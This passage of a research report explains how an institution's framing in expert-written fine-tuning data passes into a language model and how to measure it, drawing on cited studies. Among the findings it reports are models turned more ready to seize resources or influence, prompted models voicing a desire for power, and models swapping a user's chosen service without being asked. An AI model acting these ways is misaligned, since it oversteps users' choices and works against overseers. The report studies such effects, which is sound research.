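A difference in topics can produce the same word counts as a difference in framing. Suppose that 5,000 words of the source set and about 33,000 words of the comparison set discuss the harms of screening, and the rest of each set explains how to book an appointment. If both sets use "overdiagnosis" 1.2 times per 1,000 words when discussing harms, the totals are again 6 and 40, and the z-score is still −4.0, even though the institutions treat harms identically. Monroe and colleagues call sorting speeches by topic a "crucial prior step" for their purposes.

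The best remedy is to compare answers to the same questions, but this misses any framing in the choice of questions, as when ROSS's drafters took their questions from headnotes. Developers should therefore count the questions on each topic first, then compare the wording within topics.

The comparison set may have its own slant. A δ of −1.14 could mean that the source institution neglects overdiagnosis or that the others dwell on it. If the comparison answers all came from the NHS guide, which calls overdiagnosis the main risk, the second explanation would be quite plausible. Comparing the source with several institutions one at a time helps to show which is unusual, but it can't reveal a frame they all share. The four screening bodies disagree about ages and intervals, but all recommend or offer mammograms, so a comparison among them wouldn't show what a sceptic of screening would have written.

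### Checking for omissions

Word counts can show that "overdiagnosis" is rare, but an answer can explain the idea without using the term, or merely mention the term. To find what the answers leave out, a reviewer needs a list of the points they could have made.

Researchers have used such lists for years to check public websites about breast screening. *Scarce information about breast cancer screening*, an Italian study, looked for seven harms, including false alarms, overdiagnosis and radiation, and for two benefits. Two reviewers independently marked each item as clear, unclear or absent, and recorded whether the site gave any numbers. The "unclear" mark is useful because a vague mention of "some risks" would otherwise count as full coverage. In *Information on 'Overdiagnosis' in Breast Cancer Screening*, Ghanouni, Meisel and colleagues (2016) examined whether British and Australian websites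 mentioned overdiagnosis and how they described it.

Omissions are common even on sites meant to inform the public. *Online information about risks and benefits of screening mammography* (Spagnoli, Navaro and colleagues, 2018) examined ten websites in each of ten European countries. The UK sites gave the most information, but only 39 of a possible 70 items.

For a training set, the list should combine points from several institutions. The Task Force would contribute the number of false alarms over a lifetime of screening, and the NHS would contribute the right to decline an invitation. The Cancer Society would add life expectancy as a reason to stop screening, and the College of Radiology would add the earlier age at which many Asian, Black and Hispanic women develop breast cancer. Reviewers then mark each answer against the whole list without knowing which institution the answer came from.

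A 150-word answer cannot cover everything on such a list, so a point missing from one answer means very little, and the pattern across answers matters more. Suppose 6% of the source set's answers mention overdiagnosis, compared with 45% of answers of the same length to the same questions from other institutions. The experts then had room to mention overdiagnosis but consistently used the space for other points.

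Reviewers also need to agree with each other, and a simple agreement rate can flatter them. If most points are absent from most answers, two careless reviewers who each mark 90% of items absent at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5. In *Online information about mammography screening in Italy from 2014 to 2021*, the two reviewers worked separately and then discussed their disagreements. Such discussion is also a good way to find badly worded items.

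The list can introduce its own framing. The Italian studies had reasons to concentrate on harms, which information materials often play down or leave out, according to *Are benefits and harms in mammography screening given equal attention*. But the list has seven harms and only two benefits, so a leaflet that described every harm in detail would cover far more items than one that described every benefit in detail.

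One of the two listed benefits, "increased survival", is also doubtful, because earlier diagnosis can lengthen the time between diagnosis and death even if nobody lives longer. The same list includes this effect, called lead-time bias, among the harms. An answer that left out survival figures for this reason would lose a mark.

Drawing the list from several institutions reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because the list will still omit any point that all of them ignore. Developers should also ask people outside those institutions, such as patients who declined screening, what they would want an answer to mention.

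### Finding the differences within preference pairs

Preference data needs another kind of check, because what matters is how the two answers in a pair differ. Movva and colleagues developed a three-step method that finds these differences without a list of them prepared in advance.

The developer turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result describes how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret it. The developer then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from a short list of features. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for each pair.

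Next, a language model looks at five pairs of answers in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Some descriptions will be wrong, so another model reads up to 300 new pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate with its actual values. The developer can then see which preferences the dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate the answers.

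The last step uses the ratings. For each feature, the developer fits

P(raters choose A) = σ(c + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model and c is a constant. A large β means that the feature predicts the raters' choices even after allowing for their tendency to favour longer or shorter answers. On Reddit, for example, definitive and unqualified answers won 8 percentage points more often.

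Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict ratings in seven datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen pair won by answer A above a randomly chosen pair won by answer B. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. The paper reports that the features' gain over guessing was, on average, 67% of the reward model's, slightly more than the 65% calculated from the two averages. That is impressive for about four readable features per pair, but it leaves a third of the reward model's gain unexplained, and an institution's framing could easily be part of that third.

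Other tests suggest that the descriptions are meaningful. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons, and 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features can also locate harmful ratings. On LMArena, where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusals won 31 points less often, even when the request was dangerous. The researchers swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on safety questions, up from 8.9% before the swap (guessing scores 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere.

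The method can't detect a frame that both answers in a pair share, because the subtraction removes it. To find such a frame, developers would have to compare the answers with answers from other institutions.

A feature can also predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. If the answers that follow the Task Force are also better organised, raters may be choosing them for their clear structure. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a model can learn the feature either way.

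Their choice of data could matter even more for expert-written sets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may dominate the ratings, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. A developer who did the same with medical data might well remove "How often should I have a mammogram?", since the Task Force's statement gives a definite answer. A single guideline's frame is often hardest to see in the questions that look most objective to someone working from it.

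A developer could instead have a language model name the important differences in advance, but this seems to miss a lot. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a model for reasons to choose one option over another and condensed these into 10 or 15 named dimensions. The dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only about 6% among chatbot answers. The variation they missed may not all matter, and they did improve predictions of people's choices about dilemmas and films. Still, a developer who relied on such a list could overlook most of the ways two chatbot answers differ.

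Movva and colleagues' subtraction might also work on pairs of answers written from two institutions' materials, with the institution in place of the rater's choice. The features would then describe how the institutions differ, and no one would have to guess which words or omissions to count. The researchers didn't try this, and the strongest features might be house style, such as bullet points and short sentences. A person would still have to read the pairs and decide which differences could change what a patient does.

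## How can it be measured in the trained model?

Developers have to test the trained model itself, because inspecting the dataset can turn up frames that have little effect on the model and miss others that have a large one. The most direct test is a matched-source experiment, which compares copies of one model trained on different institutions' answers. The comparison needs careful controls, because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's answers.

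### Setting up the copies

Suppose doctors answer 500 questions about breast screening twice, once from the American Cancer Society's guidance and once from the US Preventive Services Task Force's statement. Developers then train two copies of the same model, a Society copy and a Task Force copy, each on the matching set of answers. Every doctor should write from both sources, since otherwise the copies might differ only because the doctors have different styles. Developers also train a mixed copy on 250 answers from each set, and a control copy on 500 medical answers unrelated to screening or to either organization.

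Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, ran a similar experiment with medical specialties instead of institutions, and their results show why the control should be medical. They trained separate copies of several open models on exam questions from each of six specialties, then tested every copy on all six. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64.0% of the cardiology questions correctly before any training, 69.3% after training on cardiology and 69.9% after training on neurology, so the gain did not depend on training on cardiology. Training on any one specialty also raised the probabilities the model gave to technical terms from all six. A copy trained on social science questions gave those terms lower probabilities than the medical copies did.

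A copy of the model trained on the Task Force's answers might mention overdiagnosis more often just because it has learned to write about medicine. Comparing it with a control trained on cookery or computer code wouldn't rule that out.

Yan and colleagues also trained a copy on all six specialties together, and it scored higher on cardiology than any other copy, at 72.9%. But it was trained on far more questions than the others, so either the variety or the quantity could explain its lead. For this reason, the mixed copy in the screening experiment gets 250 answers from each body instead of 500.

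### Four kinds of test question

| Kind of question | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "When should I start having mammograms?" | Which categories the model uses when the user supplies none |
| In a rival's categories | "I'm in the 40 to 74 group. How often should I go?" | Whether the model keeps the user's categories or replaces them |
| Asking who disagrees | "Do any medical bodies recommend something else?" | Whether the model can still describe the advice it leaves out |
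| Outside the subject | "Should I be tested for prostate cancer?" | Whether the frame extends beyond the training topic |

The questions about disagreement separate two problems that look identical in the answers to neutral questions. One model might give only the Society's advice but describe the Task Force's accurately when a user asks. Another might say that all doctors agree, even when asked. The second problem is worse, because even a user who suspects a slant can't learn about the other advice by asking the model.

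Questions in a rival's categories need particular care, because wording alone can change the stance a model takes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked ten models political questions in the terms preferred by one side of a dispute, and then in the other side's terms. Across six topics, the gap between the two sets of answers was 0.55 to 0.58 on the study's stance scale when the models wrote freely, and 0.91 to 0.97 when they chose from a list. The results were very similar for Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Developers should therefore give every copy the same wording and format, and compare the copies only with each other.

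When scorers test for inherited framing outside the subject of the training data, they need to look for features that could carry over. An answer about prostate cancer can put benefits before harms, or give numbers for only one of them, but it wouldn't divide patients by the Society's ages for mammograms.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose scorers read the answers to 200 neutral questions, without knowing which copy produced them, and mark whether each answer divides women at ages 45 and 55, as the Society does. They find these divisions in 70% of the Society copy's answers and 35% of the Task Force copy's. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.

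The difference is 0.35, and its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.047

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.09, so the difference probably lies between 0.26 and 0.44. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both copies answer the same questions, so a paired calculation will usually give a somewhat smaller margin.

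The control copy helps to interpret the difference. If it uses the Society's divisions in 0.50 of its answers, then training on the Society's material raised the share by 0.20 and training on the Task Force's material lowered it by 0.15. A share that high is quite plausible, since the base model may already favour the Society's divisions. Without the control, a developer might attribute the whole 0.35 difference to the Society's answers.

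The mixed copy is harder to interpret. A share of 0.52 could mean that about half its answers follow the Society and half follow the Task Force, so each user gets one body's view by chance. It could also mean that many answers describe both. Scorers should therefore separately count the answers that present both sets of divisions.

### Training more than once

The margin of 0.09 covers only the choice of questions and random variation in the answers. Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any parameters that developers add. Suppose that three runs on the Society's answers give shares of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78, and three runs on the Task Force's give 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The average difference is still 0.35, but a developer who trained each copy once could have found a difference anywhere from 0.22 to 0.48.

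The standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.05, so the standard error across runs is

√(0.08² / 3 + 0.05² / 3) ≈ 0.054

With only six runs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.78, and the margin becomes 0.15. The copies still clearly differ, but a true difference of 0.10 would have been indistinguishable from noise.

According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), few researchers repeat their training like this, mainly because of the cost. Skipping the repeats can lead to conclusions that don't hold up. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs that differed only in their seed produced accuracy scores up to 7.7 percentage points apart. No change to the data or the training recipe had made that much difference, and the researchers had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down.

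Some kinds of behaviour vary much less. In the same three runs, the model always reasoned in Greek, as its developers intended, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made the models more harmful with all five seeds, but by varying amounts, especially when they sampled their answers at random. The use of an institution's categories might be consistent or might vary widely between copies of a model, and developers can't know which until they have trained several.

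### How small a difference could the test find?

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts methods from other measurement sciences to detect whether fine-tuning has made a model less well behaved. Several of these methods would also work for the related problem of detecting inherited framing.

One check is a null test, in which every copy answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any gap is noise. In Kaplan's tests of self-interested behaviour, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

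Kaplan also calculates the smallest shift that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the 200 screening questions, that is 2.8 × 0.047, or 0.13, and variation between runs would make it larger. A developer who found no significant difference could conclude only that any difference was probably smaller than 0.13. Detecting a shift half that size would take four times as many questions.

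Paraphrases of one question should be counted as one question. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each main test and had a model rephrase each in six ways. The sample size was still treated as 30, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If the 200 screening prompts were 40 questions in five versions each, and the answers within each group were fairly similar, the margin of 0.09 could easily grow to 0.16.

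A single overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan's overall score did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. For framing, developers should score categories, emphasis, omissions and default viewpoint separately, because a model might adopt the Task Force's age groups while still describing the harms of screening as it did before.

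In Kaplan's experiment, the measured effect of harmful training data depended on whether the model's reasoning was switched on. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful, and compared each with a copy trained only on correct answers. The copy whose training answers were 75% harmful was 30 percentage points less likely to turn down chances to gain resources or influence with reasoning off, but only 1 point less likely with reasoning on.

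Reasoning may hide an institution's framing less than it hides a tendency to grab resources. Thinking before answering can lead a model to reject grabbing resources as wrong, but it gives the model no similar reason to reject dividing women into groups at age 45. Kaplan didn't test this, so developers should run the questions with and without reasoning.

### Breadth and amplification

Graham and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers changed what it wrote about unrelated subjects. They developed two measures that could also be used for framing inherited from an institution. One of them, *breadth*, is the range of subjects on which training changes a model's answers. For each subject, they average the shift over all the questions and count the subject if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

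By this measure, the copies trained on right-leaning and left-leaning answers both shifted on all ten main subjects, from criminal justice to cultural taste. The copy trained on balanced answers did too, but its average shift was only about a quarter as large as the right-leaning copy's, so breadth has to be read alongside the size of the shifts. Breadth also depends on which subjects the researchers thought to include, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect shifts they didn't anticipate.

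*Amplification* measures how much of a shift comes from training and not just from seeing the examples. The researchers put five of the training answers into the original model's prompt and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. Then

amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after prompting with five examples

They repeated this with five different draws of examples and averaged the results. The table shows some of the shifts, with negative numbers again meaning a move to the right.

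| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning: fine-tuned | Right-leaning: five examples | Left-leaning: fine-tuned | Left-leaning: five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, held back from training | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Health and medicine | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.13 |

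On criminal justice, the amplification for the right-leaning answers is −0.28 − 0.07, or −0.35, while for the left-leaning answers it is only +0.01.

Graham and colleagues recommend prompting with a few examples as a low-compute preview of what fine-tuning will do. The left-leaning results support this fairly well. Five examples moved the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on every subject, usually more than half as far. With the right-leaning answers, the preview worked on economics but failed on almost every other subject, and on criminal justice it moved the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

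The preview is still useful because a developer can run it in an afternoon before paying for any training. If five of the doctors' answers are enough to make a model use 45 as the dividing age for women in its advice on other matters, fine-tuning will probably have the same effect or a stronger one. If the model's advice doesn't change, the developer has learned very little.

The preview can also be accurate on average but wrong about particular attitudes. Graham and colleagues tried it on a dataset that another team had used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious. They checked for 20 attitudes that might accompany the claim, and found them in 27.4% of answers after prompting, close to the 31.5% that the other team had reported after fine-tuning. But 87% of the prompted model's answers expressed a desire for more power, compared with 51% of the fine-tuned model's.

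### Questions that should show no change

A negative control is a set of questions on which training should make no difference. Graham and colleagues' 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills worked as a negative control for the economics answers, since training on those answers barely changed the scores. The same was true of the smaller Gemma model, where no copy's score changed by more than 0.015.

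The same hobby questions failed as a control for the food safety answers, which the judge scored on a scale from scientific to credulous. Training on dry scientific answers lowered the hobby scores by 0.27, and training on wellness prose raised them by the same amount. The questions were neutral only on the political scale, because an answer about a hobby is neither left-wing nor right-wing but can easily sound more or less scientific.

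Developers who test for an institution's framing need control questions that are neutral on the feature they are scoring. If scorers count how often benefits come before harms, a question about choosing a bicycle is a poor control because its answer would also list benefits and drawbacks in some order. A question about the capital of Peru is safer, though it may be too easy to show any framing.

### Checking the AI judge

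Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge, but the judge may have inherited a frame too. If its training data often repeated the Cancer Society's advice, it might treat dividing people at age 45 as the normal way to discuss screening and fail to flag the division as one institution's category.

Kaplan argues that a judge's bias matters less when comparing two models, because a constant bias affects both and cancels out. This doesn't hold for a change that the judge can't see at all, and framing could be such a change, especially if it involves an omission that the judge would also have made. People from outside both institutions should therefore mark a sample of the answers. When Kaplan rescored 600 replies, the judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but a consistent judge can still miss the omissions it would make itself.

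Graham and colleagues checked their judge with the forced-choice test, in which a simple program counts the letters the model picks. The main results held up. On criminal justice, for example, the left-leaning copy chose the left-wing option every time, and the right-leaning copy chose it 26% of the time.

The check also showed a much larger shift in the right-leaning Gemma copy than the judge had found. The two methods measure different things, since a slight leaning can decide a forced choice while hardly affecting a paragraph of prose. *Framing the Narrative* also found larger effects with multiple choice.

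Forced choice has a more serious limitation for inherited framing, which is that it can't reveal omissions. If a developer asks whether overdiagnosis is a good reason for some women to start screening later, the question has already raised overdiagnosis, so the reply can't show whether the model would have mentioned it to a patient. Only open answers can show that. Forced choice is more useful for emphasis and categories, where the developer can offer two accurate answers that present the same facts differently.

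### Measuring concentration on one source

When a company releases only a finished model, outsiders can't retrain it to produce copies for comparison, but they can still measure how heavily its answers favour one institution or vendor. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this for code in *The Invisible Hand*. Without naming a vendor, they asked seven models to write programs for tasks such as speech recognition and sending email, and recorded whose services the programs used. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't describe current products.

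The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the n vendors from least used to most used, and let xᵢ be the number of times the model used vendor i. Then

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

If four vendors each appear in 25 of 100 programs, G is 0. If three appear 5 times each and one appears 85 times, the calculation is

G = (−3 × 5 − 1 × 5 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 85) / (4 × 100) = 240 / 400 = 0.60

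The median index across models and tasks was 0.80. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-V2.5 on speech recognition, where 98.6% of the programs used Google's service and the index was 0.94.

The highest possible value is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four vendors and 0.95 for twenty. A task with many rarely used vendors can therefore score higher than a task with few vendors, even if the leading vendor is equally dominant in both. Reporting the leading vendor's share as well, as the researchers did for speech recognition, avoids this problem.

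A high index doesn't prove that a model is biased, since programmers may also favour one service for good reasons. Zhang and colleagues compared their cloud hosting results with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in over 30% of the programs, while Microsoft had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2%. The comparison is rough, because the prompts asked for "open-source services" and the market figures cover commercial ones. Still, popularity alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap for Microsoft.

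The researchers also tested the equivalent of a question posed in a rival's categories. They gave the models programs that already used a particular service and asked for help, such as finding a bug or translating the code into another language. In about 2% of cases, the model replaced the user's service with a different vendor's without being asked. DeepSeek-V2.5 had the most concentrated preferences of the seven models when it wrote new programs, but it tied for the lowest replacement rate, 1.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest, at 3.9%. A model can thus have a strong default and still respect a choice the user has already made, and developers need both kinds of question to see the difference.

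For screening advice, the same index could measure how often a model gives each body's recommendation, but it could not identify the cause of any preference. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the models' training data and could not tell whether the preferences came from pretraining, fine-tuning or somewhere else.

### Mistaking vocabulary for a point of view

Training a model on answers about overdiagnosis makes it more likely to predict that word, whichever side the answers took. If developers measure framing by how easily the model predicts the Task Force's statement, or by how often it uses the Task Force's terms, they may detect only that it has learned some vocabulary. This effect can extend beyond the topic of the training data. Yan and colleagues found that training on neurology made even obstetrics terms more probable.

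AI judges can make a similar mistake. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 the same instruction that had produced the right-leaning training answers. Its average score on economics questions fell to 0.19, further right than the 0.31 of the copy trained on those answers. But on other subjects, the researchers found that the instruction had mostly changed the model's tone. Its answers read like an academic economist's but didn't consistently express the views in the training data.

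One remedy is to write pairs of answers that share nearly all their words but reach opposite conclusions:

- "Screening at 40 averts some deaths, and that outweighs the harm of overdiagnosis."
- "Screening at 40 averts some deaths, but the harm of overdiagnosis outweighs that."

With an open model, developers can calculate the probability of each answer and compare

log p(answer 1) / n₁ − log p(answer 2) / n₂

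where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. Familiarity with the word "overdiagnosis" raises both terms and mostly cancels, so a change in the result is better evidence of a change in what the model concludes. Small differences in grammar can still affect it, and developers should use many pairs with the sentences built in different ways.

Scorers who read open answers need a similar rule. An answer that mentions the Society's division at 45 to explain that other bodies don't use it has not adopted the Society's categories, but a program that searches for "45" would count it as having done so.

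### Political tests that move after neutral training

Ready-made political questionnaires save developers from writing their own questions. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which turns agreement or disagreement with 62 statements into an economic score and a social score. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's scores on the test reflect its training data.

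Researchers fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets. Four datasets were full of political content, such as news articles, and four were politically neutral, such as film reviews. Each model had two scores per dataset, which gave 32 comparisons for each kind of data. Scores changed significantly in 26 of the neutral comparisons and 24 of the political ones. Training on film reviews changed 37% of Llama's answers, compared with 44% for training on news.

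Asking a model to choose an option could also produce a different score from asking for its opinion, and fine-tuning sometimes changed how much the wording of the instructions mattered.

The study's results weaken the evidence from Rozado's DepolarizingGPT, because its more central scores might be partly due to fine-tuning in general and not to the think tank's material. They don't undermine Graham and colleagues' findings, since Graham and colleagues' copies moved in opposite directions. They also don't show that political training has no effect. The study's datasets with a lot of political text didn't all lean the same way, so there was no reason for them to push the scores in one direction.

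In a matched-source experiment, questionnaire scores should therefore be interpreted only as the difference between the Society copy's score and the Task Force copy's, with the control copy's score reported alongside.

### Exams written from the training source

An exam based on the same guideline as the training answers may be the most misleading test. A model that has absorbed the guideline's framing will score higher on it, and the developer will record this as an improvement in accuracy.

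Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, built tests and training data from the same guidelines. For nutrition, they had a language model extract recommended practices from the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2020–2025*, and experts checked them. One practice limits alcohol to two drinks a day for men and one for women. The model then wrote about 5,000 short stories in which someone fails to follow one of the practices. Each story became the basis for both multiple-choice questions about which practice the person had neglected and a training conversation in which an expert gives advice.

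After fine-tuning on the conversations, the larger Qwen model's average score rose from 56.1% to 57.1% on nutrition and from 62.0% to 69.0% on teaching, where both the exam and the conversations came from a single book. Chen and colleagues present these as gains in subject knowledge. They may be, since the questions require the model to recognise a problem in an unfamiliar story. But the correct answer is always the one that follows from the source. A model trained on guidance from a country with a single alcohol limit for both sexes could lose marks for advice that the country's health ministry would approve.

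ROSS's held-back memos had the same weakness, and a matched-source experiment can avoid it. Developers can sort the exam questions by whether the two institutions agree on the answer. Suppose an exam written from the Society's guidance has 100 questions, and the Task Force would give the same answer to 60 of them.

| Copy | Correct where the bodies agree | Marked correct where they disagree | Score on the Society's exam |
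|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Society's answers | 54 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 88% |
| Trained on the Task Force's answers | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66% |

The copy trained on the Society's answers scored 22 points higher overall, but the whole gap comes from questions on which the Society and the Task Force disagree. The two copies did equally well on the questions that both bodies would mark the same way. The gap therefore doesn't show that the Society's answers produced a more knowledgeable model, and an exam written from the Task Force's statement would probably have put the other copy ahead.

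## How can a framing be traced to the fine-tuning source?

A chatbot that divides women into the American Cancer Society's age groups may have learned those groups in pretraining, in the general assistant training that usually comes before specialists write anything, or from the specialists' answers. A developer who blames the specialists and pays for new answers will waste the money if the base model already had this framing.

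### Checking each stage of training

The simplest way to separate these origins is to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage and ask every copy the same questions. Suppose the Society's age groups appear in 30% of answers from the base model, 45% after general assistant training and 70% after training on doctors' answers. The doctors' answers would have added 25 percentage points, but nearly two thirds of the final share would have been present before that stage.

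General assistant training is easy to overlook because many companies start from a chat model that someone else trained. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a bias towards harmless options to this stage by testing checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. With plain-text prompts, the bias stayed flat through SFT and jumped after DPO. In a related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, the bias stayed near its starting value even after DPO. The preference data probably caused the jump, because the Instruct model's preference pairs ranked chat answers, while the Think model's ranked reasoning. A company that fine-tuned the Instruct model on medical answers would start with that bias, whatever its own experts wrote.

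A serious weakness of checkpoint comparisons is that the base model may have absorbed a frame that the test doesn't bring out, since a base model only continues text. This is partly why researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about where biases come from.

### Evidence that slants appear after pretraining

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of models from seven developers, three Western and four Chinese. They used 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. The models chose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country should name a different country in each question, so the main results use only the 31 scenarios where this usually happened.

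The researchers scored each model's preference for China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 in the base version (not significantly different from neutral) to +2.91 in the chat version, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models shifted away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Of the other three Chinese models, two shifted towards China and one, Yi, shifted slightly away. Six of the seven models therefore shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region.

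If each direction were a coin toss, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be

2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125

A t-test, which also takes account of the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032. With only seven models, this is no more than suggestive evidence of a general pattern. Qwen was also the only Chinese chat model that clearly favoured China. The French model, Mistral, scored −1.46 on favouring France when the researchers asked in English, so its shift away from China hardly reflected a preference for France.

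Even Qwen's result depended on the format. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the choice, its log-odds fell to +0.84, and its actual choices split almost evenly.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may hold preferences that their test doesn't elicit. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score means very little. Qwen's base model gave them 0.998, which makes the comparison much sounder. But the researchers couldn't tell which step or which data in Alibaba's post-training was responsible, because developers don't disclose enough. Alibaba may have intended the preference or produced it by accident while training for something else, such as helpfulness.

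### Evidence that pretraining sets the direction

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reached nearly the opposite conclusion by swapping training data between models, which its researchers call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and answers, Flan and Tulu-2, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, where a model might allocate more money to a purpose because the question first mentioned 74%.

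If the biases came from the instruction data, the versions of OLMo and T5 trained on Flan should have resembled each other. Instead, models mostly resembled others built on the same base. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which for each model is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from models in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means hardly any grouping. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned followed the same pattern.

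The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but even 0.104 is close to zero, so the base model doesn't explain most of the variation. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of their pretraining text. Flan and Tulu-2 are both broad collections, not written from a single point of view. Answers based on one medical society's guidance would probably push a model more consistently in one direction.

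The results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, show how a checkpoint comparison can mislead. On one measure of it, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). After each model's original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive. Fine-tuning had made the biases visible, but the base model had largely determined their direction. A comparison of only the base and original fine-tuned versions would have suggested that fine-tuning created the biases. Bladon and Bent didn't swap data between models, so something similar could have happened in their comparison.

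### What a correlation with the data can show

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the origin of language models' political stances in their training data. They sampled documents from the training sets of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used a language model to classify each document's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They compared these stances with the models' responses to 239 policy statements and found an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and reached 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning.

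These high correlations are poor evidence about which dataset gave a model its stances, because all the datasets lean in the same direction on each issue. The average correlation between the pretraining sets was 0.96, so OLMo 3's stances would probably have matched Falcon 2's training data almost as well as its own. Each correlation also uses only eight points, one per issue. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the model by a similar amount.

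The audit suggests how a small dataset could have an outsized effect. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, compared with 2.5% of the post-training ones. But the political content in OLMo 3's SFT data was more one-sided, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 in its main pretraining set.

### How the findings fit together

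Some of the disagreement comes from treating every repeated answer as the same kind of bias. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked several models 4,442 questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a random popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly, then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a well-known butterfly for a birthday invitation. If a model gave one answer more than 65% of the time when asked directly, they counted it as biased. They called the bias deep if the model also usually gave that answer in the everyday situations, and shallow if it didn't.

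In OLMo 3 7B, deep biases, which persist across situations, affected 9.8% of the questions before SFT, 10.8% after it and 12.6% at the end of post-training. Shallow biases, which depend on the wording, rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then to 38.9%. Pretraining therefore seems to account for most of the deep biases, while post-training adds many shallow ones. A researcher who uses one fixed wording will mostly find biases that post-training added.

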